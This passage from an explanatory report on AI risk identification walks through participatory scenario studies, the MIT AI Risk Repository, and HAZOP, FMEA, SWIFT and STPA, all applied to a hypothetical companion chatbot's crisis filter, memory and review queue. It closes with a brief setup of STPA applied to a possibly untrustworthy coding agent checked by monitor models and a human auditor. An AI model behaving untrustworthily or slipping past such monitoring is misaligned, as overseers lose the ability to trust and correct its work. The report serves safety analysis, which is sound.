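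Finally, the company shows participants the entries that came from their accounts, asks whether the entries are right, and tells them what it changed or why it changed nothing. The sister, for example, may notice that the entry describes a slow reply when she reported a refusal. This step is easy to skip because the register looks finished without it.

### How scenario writing worked in a study of news

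Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) provide the most fully documented example in *Anticipating Impacts*. They asked people in the European Union how generative AI could harm the news. They first tried the task in two workshops with more than 30 people, then online with 30 Dutch residents. Respondents had trouble inventing characters unlike themselves, so the final version of the task told them whom to write about.

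The researchers recruited 52 people for each of three groups: news consumers, content creators (such as journalists and copywriters) and technology developers. Participants read a short introduction to what generative AI can do, where it fails and how it is developing. They then wrote a story of about 300 words, set five years in the future in their own society. Each story needed a time and place, characters with motives, a main character from the writer's own group, and a plot that led to some harm. Participants could write in their native language. Afterwards, they explained what could reduce the risk and who should be responsible. The researchers paid each participant £11, with a £2 bonus for the best tenth of the stories.

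Of the 156 stories, 20 were off the subject. The researchers removed another 17 that showed at least two of four signs of machine writing, such as a high score from an AI detector or a story finished in under 20 minutes. That left 35 stories by consumers, 41 by creators and 43 by developers. Two researchers separately labeled every passage that described a harm in 30 of these stories. They compared their labels and agreed on a scheme, which one of them applied to the rest and extended as new harms appeared. The final scheme had ten themes containing about fifty specific impacts.

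| Theme | Who raised it |
|---|---|
| Media quality | Nearly everyone, with the most varied detail from creators |
| Trustworthiness of the media | All groups, most prominently consumers |
| Well-being, such as addiction or damage to a reputation | Mainly consumers |
| Security, such as hacking | Few people, mainly developers |
| Human autonomy | A few consumers and developers, no creators |
| Labor, politics, legal rights, social cohesion, education | All groups |

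The differences probably support asking several groups. But consumers had to write about a consumer and developers about a developer, which by itself would steer consumers toward personal distress and developers toward hacking. The study can't separate the effect of what people knew from the effect of the character they had to write about.

Kieslich and colleagues also compared the stories with published lists of risks from language models and image generators. They consider the economic position of media workers and the moral trade-offs they face to be new themes. In one story, a journalist named Alejandro has to choose between using an unreliable AI tool and doing slower research himself. But one of those lists, a 2021 review by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, already had a category for harms from automation, and expert workshops run by Irene Solaiman and colleagues had produced a category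 called "labor and creativity". Alejandro's dilemma fits these categories under a loose matching rule, but it is a new scenario under a strict one, because neither heading describes how pressure on a journalist leads to a false story. The study therefore shows that participants added detail that a register could use, but not that they discovered a kind of harm unknown to experts.

The participants also left out a topic that several expert lists include. None of their stories mentioned AI's environmental harms. The researchers note that their task directed people's attention to the news, so the omission may reflect the instructions as much as the participants' knowledge.

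### Chatbot stories and a general method

The later chatbot study used the same technique on a product closer to the example. Its 106 American participants wrote about the future effects of personal chatbots, good or bad. Forty described harm to individuals, including users who became dependent and isolated, and 26 described harm to society. Most of the worries were about what people would lose, such as social skills or creativity, by relying on chatbots that worked as intended.

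A few ideas, such as a decline in religion or a falling birth rate, came from only one person each. Kieslich and colleagues call these the long tail and recommend following them up with the groups concerned, such as religious communities. This also suits a risk register, because a register keeps scenarios even when few people support them.

The researchers say that one theme, what it means to be human once machines can do human work, goes beyond earlier impact assessments, which mostly dealt with tangible and measurable risks. That may be true, but philosophers have discussed the subject for decades. It is also hard to turn into a register entry, because it has no particular victim or chain of events. The study again offers good evidence that participants emphasize different things than experts do, but only weak evidence that experts had missed scenarios.

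Kieslich and colleagues have since presented the technique as a general method called scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning. Its main product is written stories about people using a technology in a particular setting, which explore possible futures without trying to predict the actual one. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024), in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, argue that most impact assessments look for risks already known, and that stories can bring up others.

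*Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the method and adds a guidebook for researchers, policy makers and legislators. It proposes the method as a complement to existing risk assessments, which is sensible because the stories and the expert lists each left out a lot. The paper argues for the method with examples, so the case that stories reveal unknown risks still rests on the earlier studies.

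### Surveys, dialogues and audits

A survey can reach more people with less effort from each. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 Americans to choose a use of AI and describe what could go wrong if someone misused it and, separately, if it worked badly. The answers included harms that the list by Solaiman and colleagues left out or described in less detail, such as distrust of institutions, which about one answer in 18 mentioned. Participants seldom mentioned environmental harm or the working conditions of people who prepare data for AI, though experts had discussed both.

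However, a patient who stops trusting doctors after a wrong diagnosis by an AI system would fit under the experts' heading "trustworthiness and autonomy". The survey supports Mun and colleagues' view that the two approaches are complementary, but much of what it added was detail within the experts' categories.

The Global AI Dialogues gave people more time. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions of three and a half or six hours with laypeople in Nigeria, Japan and Germany in July and August 2024. Each dialogue was about generative AI in education, public services, or arts and culture. Participants discussed the future they wanted and the consequences of using the technology, assessed the risks, mapped the people involved and proposed measures. Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags later extended the series to six countries (*Anticipating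 Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*, 2025).

The mapping exercise is especially useful for a register because a participant may name an affected group that the organizers didn't think to invite. But the dialogues were designed to produce policy recommendations, and their main comparison is between countries, so they can show that concerns differ from place to place. Showing that laypeople found harms experts had missed would require an expert list for the same use of AI in the same country.

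In a user audit, people examine what a system does. In *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022), 17 people without technical training audited a popular model that rates how toxic online comments are. Each participant rated a small number of comments. A tool used these ratings to predict how that person would rate thousands more, and showed where the predictions differed most from the model's scores. Participants then looked for patterns and wrote a report.

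The 17 participants found problems that formal audits had already identified, and some that had received little attention. The model was too lenient with veiled hatred that reinforces a stigma, and too strict with slurs that marginalized groups have reclaimed. This is the best evidence here that participation can add to what experts find, because the participants worked on a real system and their findings could be compared with earlier audits. Even so, calling a problem "underreported" is a weaker claim than calling it "unknown", and the participants had a purpose-built tool that earlier auditors lacked. The chatbot company could run a similar audit of its crisis filter, asking people who have been suicidal to judge which invented messages it should have flagged.

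### A comparison that would settle the matter

None of these studies gave the same task to experts and affected people and then counted what each group alone had found. Comparing affected people's answers with published expert lists is a poor substitute, because experts may have left a harm out on purpose. For example, the 2026 edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues concentrates on emerging risks and drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition covered. Comparing users' stories with the newer edition alone would make it look as if users had discovered problems that the experts already knew well.

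A fair test would also have to account for the number of people asked, since adding any twenty people to a panel will usually add scenarios. Suppose twenty experts list scenarios for the companion chatbot, and the company freezes their list. It then gives the same instructions, time and pay to two new groups, one of twenty more experts and one of twenty users, former users and relatives. Judges who don't know who wrote what use one strict rule to match duplicates and discard anything irrelevant or impossible. If the new experts add 15 scenarios and the affected people add 16, almost all of the gain comes from asking more people. If the affected people add 30, their experience is the likely reason for the difference. Later incidents could then show whether the additional scenarios mattered.

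The test is inexpensive by the standards of AI research. Until someone runs it, the case for participation rests on plausible reasoning, one small audit, and the fairness of consulting people about risks they will bear. The fairness argument would still hold even if the experts did better in the test.

### Power, samples and burden

Critics object that participation without power lets a company look responsible while changing nothing. *Participatory Governance of AI* (Connected by Data, 2025) reports that practitioners at an October 2025 summit session said participation often feels performative. Kieslich and colleagues (2024) add that whoever runs an assessment decides which impacts count, and that companies may choose the risks they can control with the least disruption to their business. A company may even prefer not to ask its users about harms, because it would struggle to call a harm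 unforeseeable after they had described it in writing.

Defenders can reply that a scenario is useful in a register even if the person who supplied it has no vote, but this is true only if the scenario stays there. The company could promise to record its reasons for deleting any scenario, as in the expert workshops, and to show them to an outside reviewer. This would still not give the people consulted a say over whether to launch the product, which many critics want and no method of compiling a register can provide.

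A second complaint is that the samples are small and unrepresentative. Participants in the news study were mostly white and well educated, and the chatbot study included only fluent English speakers living in the United States. This is a serious fault when estimating how common a worry is, but it matters less for finding scenarios, because it takes only one person to report a scenario such as being turned away by customer support. The sample still determines which scenarios can be found, so the register's note of missing expertise should also cover missing groups.

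Participation can also be a burden. Describing his son's last conversations with a chatbot can cause a bereaved father distress that payment does not make up for, and companies may keep returning to the same few support groups. A language model could play the father to spare him this, but it has no experience of its own to report. Kieslich and colleagues advise researchers to build trust with marginalized groups, learn their history, and accept that some people will be unable or unwilling to take part. A company can reduce the burden by first reading the complaints, reviews and letters it already has, then asking people only for what these do not contain.

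### Harms that no participant can perceive

Some harms are invisible to everyone who suffers them. Suppose the crisis filter misses 10 percent of warnings from native speakers and 20 percent from people writing in a second language. Each user sees only their own conversation, so none of them can tell that the filter misses one group's warnings twice as often. Slow changes to institutions are also hard to see. If lonely people call a local helpline less because they have the chatbot, the helpline may lose its funding, and those who later need to talk to a person won't know why nobody answers.

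Participants can still imagine harms beyond their own experience. About a quarter of the writers in the chatbot study described harm to society, including mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few companies. But they have no advantage over experts in imagining such harms. To find harms that participants can't observe themselves, the company needs statistics on the filter's errors by language, and someone who follows the helpline's finances over several years. Participants can suggest where to look, for instance when two of them mention that the filter seems to misunderstand their English.

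### What coding removes

Sorting stories into a taxonomy makes them easier to count and compare, but may remove the details that a register needs. In the news study, "addiction" and "mental harm" are labels for stories in which a particular person was harmed in a particular way. The survey by Mun and colleagues has a "general harm" category that includes answers such as "More people would be hurt". Nobody could design a control from answers like that.

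Coders also disagree about how to categorize answers. In that survey, three researchers developed the categories by hand using about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4, a language model, applied them to the rest. On a test set, its agreement with the researchers was 0.66 for harms from misuse and 0.67 for harms from poor performance, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable for describing broad trends but risky for a register, where one misfiled answer may be the only report of a scenario.

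A register can avoid some of this loss by using categories only as an index and keeping the chain of events as the entry. Chandra (2025) also kept both. It turned a survey of 283 people into a taxonomy of psychological risks that relates an AI system's behavior to the impact and the context, then used vignettes, or short illustrative stories, to show how the three connect. In a register, the sister's account could then be counted under "mental health", and an engineer who opened it would still read that she wrote to the company and that it refused to listen.

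## Checklists, guidewords and part-by-part analysis

The sister's account reached the register because someone thought to ask her. Every workshop and interview depends on who takes part and what they remember. A team can reduce that dependence by working through a published list of known risks, or by asking a fixed question about every part of a product diagram. Both methods are duller than brainstorming, but they make people look at parts of the product that nobody was worried about.

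### A list of other people's lists

The MIT AI Risk Repository, from which Saeri and colleagues took the 24 risks for their Delphi panel, collects risks from other classifications. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe searching research databases for classifications of AI risk in April 2024. The search, reference lists and expert suggestions produced 17,288 records. Software ranked these by likely relevance, so people had to screen only 7,945. The team read 91 in full and kept 43. Experts have since recommended many more documents, and the team accepted 31. From these 74 documents, the researchers extracted 1,725 risks, keeping the original wording as far as they could. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

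To sort the entries, the researchers took an existing classification, tried to fit the risks into it, changed it where they didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories worked. They did this twice, for two purposes. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. If a thief publishes a user's conversations, the cause is human and the outcome is intentional and occurs after deployment. If a persona agrees with a deluded user, the cause is an AI system and the outcome is unintentional, but it also occurs after deployment. Each question can also be answered "other" when a case is mixed or unclear.

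The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm into seven domains, which are divided into 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

The average source document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, or a third. The narrowest covers one and the broadest covers 20, or 83 percent. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* gives older figures from the 2024 version, in which the average document covered 34 percent of 23 subdomains and the broadest covered 70 percent. Over 75 percent of the documents in the current version discuss the safety and failures of AI systems, but only 7 percent discuss risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3 percent discuss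 the welfare of AI systems.

Laws and policies are unlikely to fill these two gaps. The MIT AI Risk Initiative had a language model rate about 1,000 governance documents, most of them American, and the same two subdomains were among the least covered. A company that takes its headings from one framework will probably start with most of the subdomains missing.

### Why a taxonomy looks more complete than it is

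The 24 subdomains, drawn from 74 documents, may not cover everything that might go wrong. The coverage percentages compare each document only with what the others contain. A kind of risk that all 74 leave out has no subdomain, so omitting it doesn't lower any document's percentage.

Since 2024 the number of entries in the repository has more than doubled, while the number of subdomains has risen from 23 to 24. The list of subdomains may be nearly complete, or people who sort new risks may tend to put them under existing subdomains, so the repository's growth doesn't show how much is missing. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that starting from an existing classification imposes a particular "lens". Only one person sorted each entry, and the researchers have not tested whether outsiders would sort risks the same way.

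The search excluded documents in languages other than English, and those about a single sector, a single category of risk or a very specific tool. It would normally exclude a classification of the psychological harms of companion apps, which matters more to the chatbot company than to most. Ziosi and colleagues note that specialized taxonomies for chatbots and for mental health now exist, so the company should look for those too. The repository's December 2025 update did add one closely related report, from the American research organization MITRE, which classifies risks from 135 real incidents involving chatbots.

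A more common problem is that a team can tick off a heading without writing a scenario for it. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, and say that organizations can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant one. The chatbot company could write a sentence for each of the 24 subdomains in an afternoon. Under "overreliance and unsafe use" it might put "we remind users that the persona is an AI". The checklist would then be complete, but the register would still have no entry for the user whose veiled mention of suicide gets past the filter.

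Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, similarly objects that attempts to collect every possible AI harm do not show how a harm applies to a particular system, what its consequences would be, how likely it is or how to find it. The people who overlooked a missing battery branch in a diagram of car faults would probably also overlook a missing subdomain in a list of AI harms.

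The headings are more useful as questions. For each one, the team writes at least one chain of events for its own product, or a reason why there is none. "Unequal performance across groups" leads fairly directly to the crisis filter that misses more warnings from people writing in a second language. If a heading suggests nothing, the team can look up the entries beneath it. Each entry has a quotation and page number from its source, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. The team should consult the repository, like any published list, after writing its own scenarios. It will also have to judge how the risks interact and how serious they are, because the repository records neither.

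### Four ways to take a product apart

Engineers and hospital staff also use prompts based on the specific product or process. They divide it into parts and ask the same questions about each, or start with one harm and break down its causes.

| Method | What the team takes apart | Prompt | What one row of the worksheet contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | A design, in sections that each have a stated purpose | Guidewords such as "no", "more" or "late" | Section, guideword, deviation, causes, consequences, safeguards, action |
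| Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT) | A process, step by step | "What if…?" | Question, consequences, safeguards, ranking, action |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Components, or the steps of a process | "How could this fail?" | Part, failure, cause, effect, three scores, action |
| Fishbone diagram | The causes of one harm | "Why?" or "How might that occur?" | No worksheet; each branch of the diagram has a type of cause, a cause, and the causes behind it |

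### Guidewords on a chatbot's memory

Engineers at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries developed HAZOP in the 1960s for chemical plants. A team might take one pipe, apply the guideword "more" to its flow, and ask what could cause the excess and what would happen next. The usual guidewords are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", and many teams add words for timing, such as "early" and "late".

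The team first writes down what each part is meant to do, because a deviation is a departure from that intention. For the companion chatbot's memory, the intention might be "store accurately what a user confides, and bring it up with that user when it helps". Applying five guidewords to this intention gives five rows, shown here without the section and safeguards columns.

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Action |
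|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The chatbot does not recall that a user once took an overdose | A model update breaks the link to the memory store | It answers her question about painkillers as it would anyone's, and she takes a dangerous amount | Test recall of safety-related facts after every update |
| More | It mentions a painful memory far more often than the user wants | The software favors memories that get long replies | A bereaved mother reads about her son's death every night and stops sleeping | Limit unprompted mentions of painful subjects |
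| Part of | It stores "I want to stop my tablets" but not "my doctor says I should wait" | The software shortens long conversations | The persona congratulates him on stopping, and he relapses | Keep medical statements in full |
| Late | It deletes a memory a week after the user asked | Deletion runs once a week | The persona mentions her plan to leave a violent husband while he is listening | Block deleted memories at once |
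| Reverse | It stores its own invention as something the user confided | The software confuses the two speakers | It "reminds" a user that his brother hit him, and he breaks off contact | Record who said what |

The guideword "reverse" is puzzling when applied to a memory, until someone asks what could travel in the wrong direction. Puzzles like this help a team find failures it doesn't already expect. Some combinations suggest no failures, and the team notes this and moves on. The method is slow, because ten functions and nine guidewords make 90 discussions, which fill a working day at five minutes each.

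HAZOP has trouble with harm from a function that works as intended. Suppose the persona's memory never fails, and a user finds that it remembers everything he tells it while his wife forgets. He gradually stops confiding in her. No guideword fits easily, because nothing has deviated. Khlaaf argues that safety work must cover harm from systems that work as intended, as well as harm from failures.

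The method also needs an intention precise enough that analysts can identify departures from it. "Store accurately what a user confides" is precise enough, but "be good company" probably isn't, and conversation is most of what the chatbot does.

### What if, how could it fail, and why

SWIFT is less structured than HAZOP and quicker. A facilitator goes through a process and asks what would happen if something departed from normal practice, using prompts written for that process. For the chatbot's crisis reviews, the facilitator might ask what happens if the flagged conversation is in Portuguese, if the reviewer's shift ends halfway through it, or if the user receives a helpline number and replies that he was joking. The answers can cover any kind of problem, but they depend on which questions the facilitator asks. A facilitator who has never worked nights may not think to ask about the change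 of shift.

*Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety* describes a study in which group SWIFT sessions on surgical patients' care identified 102 risks. The top 20 recommendations addressed about 75 percent of the total estimated risk. That total includes only the risks the sessions identified, so the percentage doesn't account for any they missed.

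FMEA has a long history in the aerospace and car industries. The team lists the ways each part or step can fail, with causes and effects. It then scores each failure for severity, probability and detectability, usually from 1 to 10, where a high detectability score means the failure is hard to notice. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. In one row for the chatbot, the team might record that the crisis filter (part) misses a veiled mention of suicide (failure) because users have learned to avoid the words that trigger the filter (cause), so a user gets no help and is injured (effect). With scores of 10, 5 and 9, its risk priority number is 450. The team might then test the filter every month on newly collected euphemisms.

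Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, object to multiplying the scores. The scores are only rankings, so a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4, and very different failures can receive the same number. For example, a fatal mixture of medicines with scores of 10, 2 and 3 gets 60, and so does a reminder that often arrives a minute late, with scores of 2, 10 and 3. Teams commonly act only on failures above a chosen cut-off, as *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* explains. A company that uses FMEA to fill a register should keep every row, whatever its number.

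FMEA works best on parts with a definite job, such as the chatbot's filter, memory store and payment system. The rented language model is harder to analyze. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but that modern neural networks are not well suited to this approach. The model may therefore end up as a single row, "gives a harmful answer", which hides a large share of the scenarios the company needs to find.

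Khlaaf also objects that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software fails because of how people designed it. An analysis of defects in parts also misses failures of the whole system. Suppose the memory store correctly recalls a wedding anniversary and the scheduler correctly messages a user who has been silent for a day. A new widow then gets cheerful congratulations at midnight, although neither part has failed. STPA, which examines how the parts of a system control one another, is better suited to such cases.

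A fishbone diagram starts with a harm and works back to its causes. The team writes the harm at the head of the fish, draws a bone for each type of cause, such as people, procedures or equipment, and keeps asking "why?". Koessler and Schuett recommend it to AI companies because it is simple and structures brainstorming. They leave out techniques that engineers developed for hardware reliability.

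Suppose a team draws a fishbone diagram for the harm "a user runs into debt buying gifts". He keeps buying because the persona thanks him warmly each time, which it does because the company instructed it to be appreciative. Nobody steps in because the person who handles refunds sees complaints but not spending. An appreciative persona could do other damage too, for instance by thanking a user for staying up all night to talk, so a cause found in one diagram can lead to a new scenario. But the team has to think of a harm before it can draw the diagram, so the method mostly adds detail to a register that already has the right harms in it.

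### Starting from what the system can do

Wisakanto and colleagues propose a way to divide up an AI system without taking the model apart. Their aspect-oriented hazard analysis has four categories, which are capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and impact domains. Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system work and interact with the world. Impact domains are the areas of individual life, society and nature where harm can occur. Each category divides into groups, then single aspects, then clusters of hazards and finally individual hazards. The lowest levels include examples, but assessors have to add others for their own system.

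For the companion chatbot, capabilities would include emotional conversation and persuasion. Domain knowledge would include psychology and medicines. Affordances would include its memory store, unprompted messages, web search and gift shop. Impact domains would include users' health, money and family ties. The team then examines these aspects in three ways.

In bottleneck analysis, the team takes one aspect at a time, supposes that it reaches the highest level plausible for the system while everything else stays the same, and asks what harm becomes possible. For example, the team might ask what could happen if the chatbot became as persuasive as a very good salesperson while its memory and the gift shop stayed the same. This question suits the product because the rented model keeps changing, and a register that describes only today's model could be out of date by the spring.

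Competence-incompetence analysis looks for harms an AI system could cause by doing something well or by doing it badly. The memory that replaces a wife's attention is an example of the first kind, which HAZOP tends to miss, and the forgotten overdose is an example of the second. The two can also combine, as when a chatbot that is good at winning trust but bad at arithmetic gives a wrong dose. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms. They also consider these harder to predict, because standard measures such as accuracy mainly detect failures.

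In aspect interaction analysis, a team considers what two aspects could do together that neither could do alone. For example, web search and emotional memory might let the persona find a user's estranged daughter online and urge him to visit her. With twelve aspects, a team can check all 66 pairs but probably not all 220 groups of three. For larger combinations, Wisakanto and colleagues advise working from known or imagined threats instead of trying them all.

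They chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is sensible for identification, because a team can study any scenario on the list more closely later, but only if it is there. They also let the categories overlap, so the same scenario will turn up several times and the team will need its matching rule to spot the duplicates. The four categories come from reasoning about how any intelligent system acts on the world. This helps with a technology that has a short record of accidents, but sound reasoning can still produce a poor list. A direct test would be to give separate teams the same product and compare what they find, as healthcare researchers have done with SWIFT and FMEA.

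### Same process, different lists

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared SWIFT with a healthcare version of FMEA at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and requires regular blood tests. One group used each method, and each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The groups worked on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service. SWIFT took two hours and FMEA took six, partly because the FMEA group also analyzed how to control the risks. Two researchers then matched the two groups' lists.

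| | SWIFT | Healthcare FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks identified | 61 | 72 |
| Full match on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partial match | 11 | 14 |
| No match | 33 | 42 |

More than half of the risks on each list had no counterpart on the other. The match counts differ slightly between the columns because one entry could match two on the other list. The unmatched risks included important ones. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyze further, and none of these had a full match on the SWIFT list.

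The two researchers agreed only moderately on their first attempt at matching the lists, scoring 0.48 out of 1 after allowing for chance, so they added a category for partial matches. A looser rule would have produced more overlap, but it could hardly have made the lists equivalent, since one included failing to record an appointment and the other included failing to make sure that the patient understood a new dose.

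Different people used each method, so the experiment can't show whether the methods or the people caused the difference. An earlier experiment by Shebl and colleagues suggests that changing the people is enough to produce a difference. Teams from two hospitals in the same English health trust separately applied FMEA to the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. According to Westgard's summary in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (2012), each team identified about 50 failures, and only 17 were common to both. One team found 21 causes and the other 32, with 10 in common, and the teams did not agree on the five most important failures.

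Each hospital team therefore found about a third of what the other found. In the warfarin study, the share was also about a third, with partial matches counted as half. The processes and matching rules differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Still, both results suggest that the chatbot company would gain more from a second team than from a long debate about which method to use.

The staff time required also favours SWIFT. Westgard quotes an estimate that a healthcare FMEA takes 96 hours of staff time, from eight meetings of an hour and a half with eight people. The SWIFT group found its 61 risks in ten hours of participants' time. Potts and colleagues consider FMEA more effective because it found more risks and more serious ones, but the FMEA group had three times as long. Several SWIFT sessions with different people would probably widen the chatbot's register more than one thorough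 FMEA. Each session should still leave enough time for discussion, because in *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, groups with little time for it mainly recorded common failures from routine practice.

A nearly complete list would have contained most of what the other group found, so the low overlap is evidence that each group missed a lot. Potts and colleagues estimate from the overlap that the service might have about 190 risks in all. A company that has done one analysis with one team has no good grounds for saying that it has identified its risks, even if its worksheet is full. Yet single analyses are normal. In the radiotherapy review, 49 of 62 studies used only one method.

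Shebl and colleagues also compared the hospital teams' lists with three years of recorded incidents. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, two were prescriptions for the wrong route (the way a drug enters the body) and seven were missed doses. The two teams had listed more than 80 different failures between them but missed the most frequently reported problem. The sample is small and includes only incidents that staff reported, most of which did little or no harm. Still, the omission is striking because the failure is so simple. In a HAZOP, applying the guideword "no" to "give the dose" would have prompted the team to consider it. An FMEA team also asks how each step could fail, but it has no fixed prompt for the step not happening at all.

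The warfarin groups missed some risks because they worked from a diagram that covered only the steps under the service's own control. Earlier investigations had found that communication with family doctors and other services was a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. The FMEA group discussed patients' understanding of their treatment but set it aside because it did not fit the format, and it never reached the final results. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the handling of sharp instruments, although the clinic takes blood.

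A diagram of the chatbot's crisis process would probably end where a reviewer sends the user a helpline number, and so leave out whether anyone answers the phone. Potts and colleagues advise teams to record such matters instead of rejecting them as out of scope, and to review regularly whether the scope should change. The chatbot company could simply keep a page headed "does not fit" beside the worksheet, and name a person who must deal with every line on it before the company approves the register.

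## Finding harms that arise from interactions and cascades

The midnight congratulations to a new widow would probably end up on the "does not fit" page, because neither the memory store nor the scheduler had failed. A part-by-part search checks each part against its intended job, but this harm came from what the scheduler did with the memory store's correct output. The remedy is a rule about how the two parts work together: the scheduler must not send congratulations for a date connected with someone who has died.

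*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) lists 17 risks, including "Lack of System-Level Safety", which it describes as unsafe combinations of safe components. A team can't check every combination, even in a small product, but it can look for a few patterns that lead to such harm.

### Four patterns to look for

In a compound scenario, several conditions occur at once, and none would cause the harm alone. For example, a user of the companion chatbot writes about suicide in Portuguese on a public holiday, when the only reviewer who reads Portuguese is away. The team should ask which conditions it assumes will not coincide. Multiplying the conditions' probabilities can greatly understate the scenario's likelihood, because the conditions may be linked. In this example, reviewers take time off on holidays, which is also when many lonely people feel worst.

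In a cascade, one failure causes the next, as when a model update distresses hundreds of users and their messages fill the reviewers' queue. Cascades are worst when later failures aggravate earlier ones. Darius and colleagues give the example of Italy's 2003 blackout, when a power grid failure spread to the communication network. The blackout got worse because each network depended on the other. Something similar could happen with the chatbot's queue if users who get no answer write again and set off more flags. For each failure, the team should ask what it would overload and whether the overload would make the original failure worse.

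A common cause is one flaw behind many failures that seem independent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that copies of one AI agent share its flaws, so they can all fail together in a way that independently minded employees would not. Suppose the chatbot company adds a second crisis filter, and each filter misses 10 percent of warnings. If their errors are independent, both filters will miss about 1 percent of warnings. If both run on the same rented model and miss the same euphemisms, that share could be close to 10 percent, and the second filter would add almost nothing. Other companion apps may rent the model too. A bad update could then send all their users to the same helpline on the same night, and no single company's register would show the total.

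When harm accumulates slowly, there is no single moment at which something goes wrong. Darius and colleagues describe an imagined welfare system in which one program marks a citizen's application as high-risk. Other programs copy the mark and treat it as fact, and the citizen faces more checks and gets less help. Something similar could happen in the chatbot's memory if a summarizing program records that a user "often jokes about dying". The persona and the filter read the note and give his later warnings less weight. Each warning that gets no response then makes the note look more accurate. To find such scenarios, the team can list every record that the system writes and later reads as evidence.

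### STPA on the crisis service

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for finding such interactions. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set it out in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), and engineers use it in aviation, rail and defense. It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is any person, team or program that directs something else, and it can cause an accident by giving the wrong instruction, even if nothing is broken.

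The team starts with losses, the outcomes it wants to prevent. For the chatbot, one loss is that a user dies or is injured. The team then names the conditions of the whole system that would lead to the loss if outside circumstances were bad enough. The STPA term for these is "hazards", but "hazardous states" is clearer because "hazard" can also mean a single property, such as the persona's readiness to agree. One hazardous state is that a user is in danger and nobody who could help knows. Inverting that state gives the safety constraint that someone who can help must know when a user is in danger.

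The second step is to draw a diagram of the control structure, with arrows for control actions and feedback. The company's managers write the persona's instructions, set the filter's threshold and decide how many reviewers work at night. The filter puts conversations in the reviewers' queue. A reviewer can take over a conversation from the persona, give the user a helpline number and hand the conversation back. As feedback, reviewers see what the user writes, and managers see the number of flags and the length of the queue. Drawing the arrows shows the team that nobody at the company learns whether the user called the helpline.

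In the third step, the team asks how each control action could be unsafe. STPA has four prompts for this, applied here to a reviewer taking over a conversation.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The reviewer leaves a user in danger with the persona |
| Taking it causes danger | The reviewer interrupts a user who was quoting a song; she feels watched and hides her next crisis |
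| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The reviewer takes over an hour after the user has stopped replying |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The reviewer sends a helpline number and hands the conversation back while the user is still in danger |

The prompts resemble HAZOP's guidewords, but the team applies them to decisions, including those of managers. At this stage, the team does not ask why anyone would act this way or whether a safeguard exists.

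The team addresses those questions in the fourth step, when it writes causal scenarios for each unsafe control action. The cause may be a broken part, but it may also be a bad rule, missing feedback, conflicting goals or a controller's mistaken picture of what it controls.

### A scenario in which every part works

In the first row of the table, a careful reviewer leaves a user in danger with the persona because she has not opened his conversation. Forty others are ahead of it in the queue, which puts the conversations with the highest current scores first so that the most distressed users get help soonest. This user's score is high at eleven but low by midnight, because the persona has comforted him, as the company instructed, and he is writing more calmly. He still intends to end his life, and by morning he is in intensive care.

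The filter correctly measured the distress in his messages, the queue sorted the scores correctly, and the reviewers worked through it in order. The mistake is to assume that calmer writing means less danger when the product's persona is good at making people write calmly. An update that made the persona more comforting would therefore make the queue more dangerous. The company could sort conversations by their highest score in the past day and let only a reviewer move a user down the queue.

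A HAZOP team might also have found that the reviewer was late, but it could easily have stopped at "too few reviewers". With STPA, the analyst examines the information behind the reviewer's decision, which leads to the persona. None of the four prompts covers the effect of comfort on the score, so the analyst still has to notice it.

### The 2025 trial on frontier AI

Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that writes code and runs experiments inside an AI company. The agent can use the web and may be untrustworthy, so other models and a human auditor check its work. The setting came from a safety case that Korbak and colleagues sketched earlier in 2025. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, that the risk of using a system for a given purpose is acceptable.

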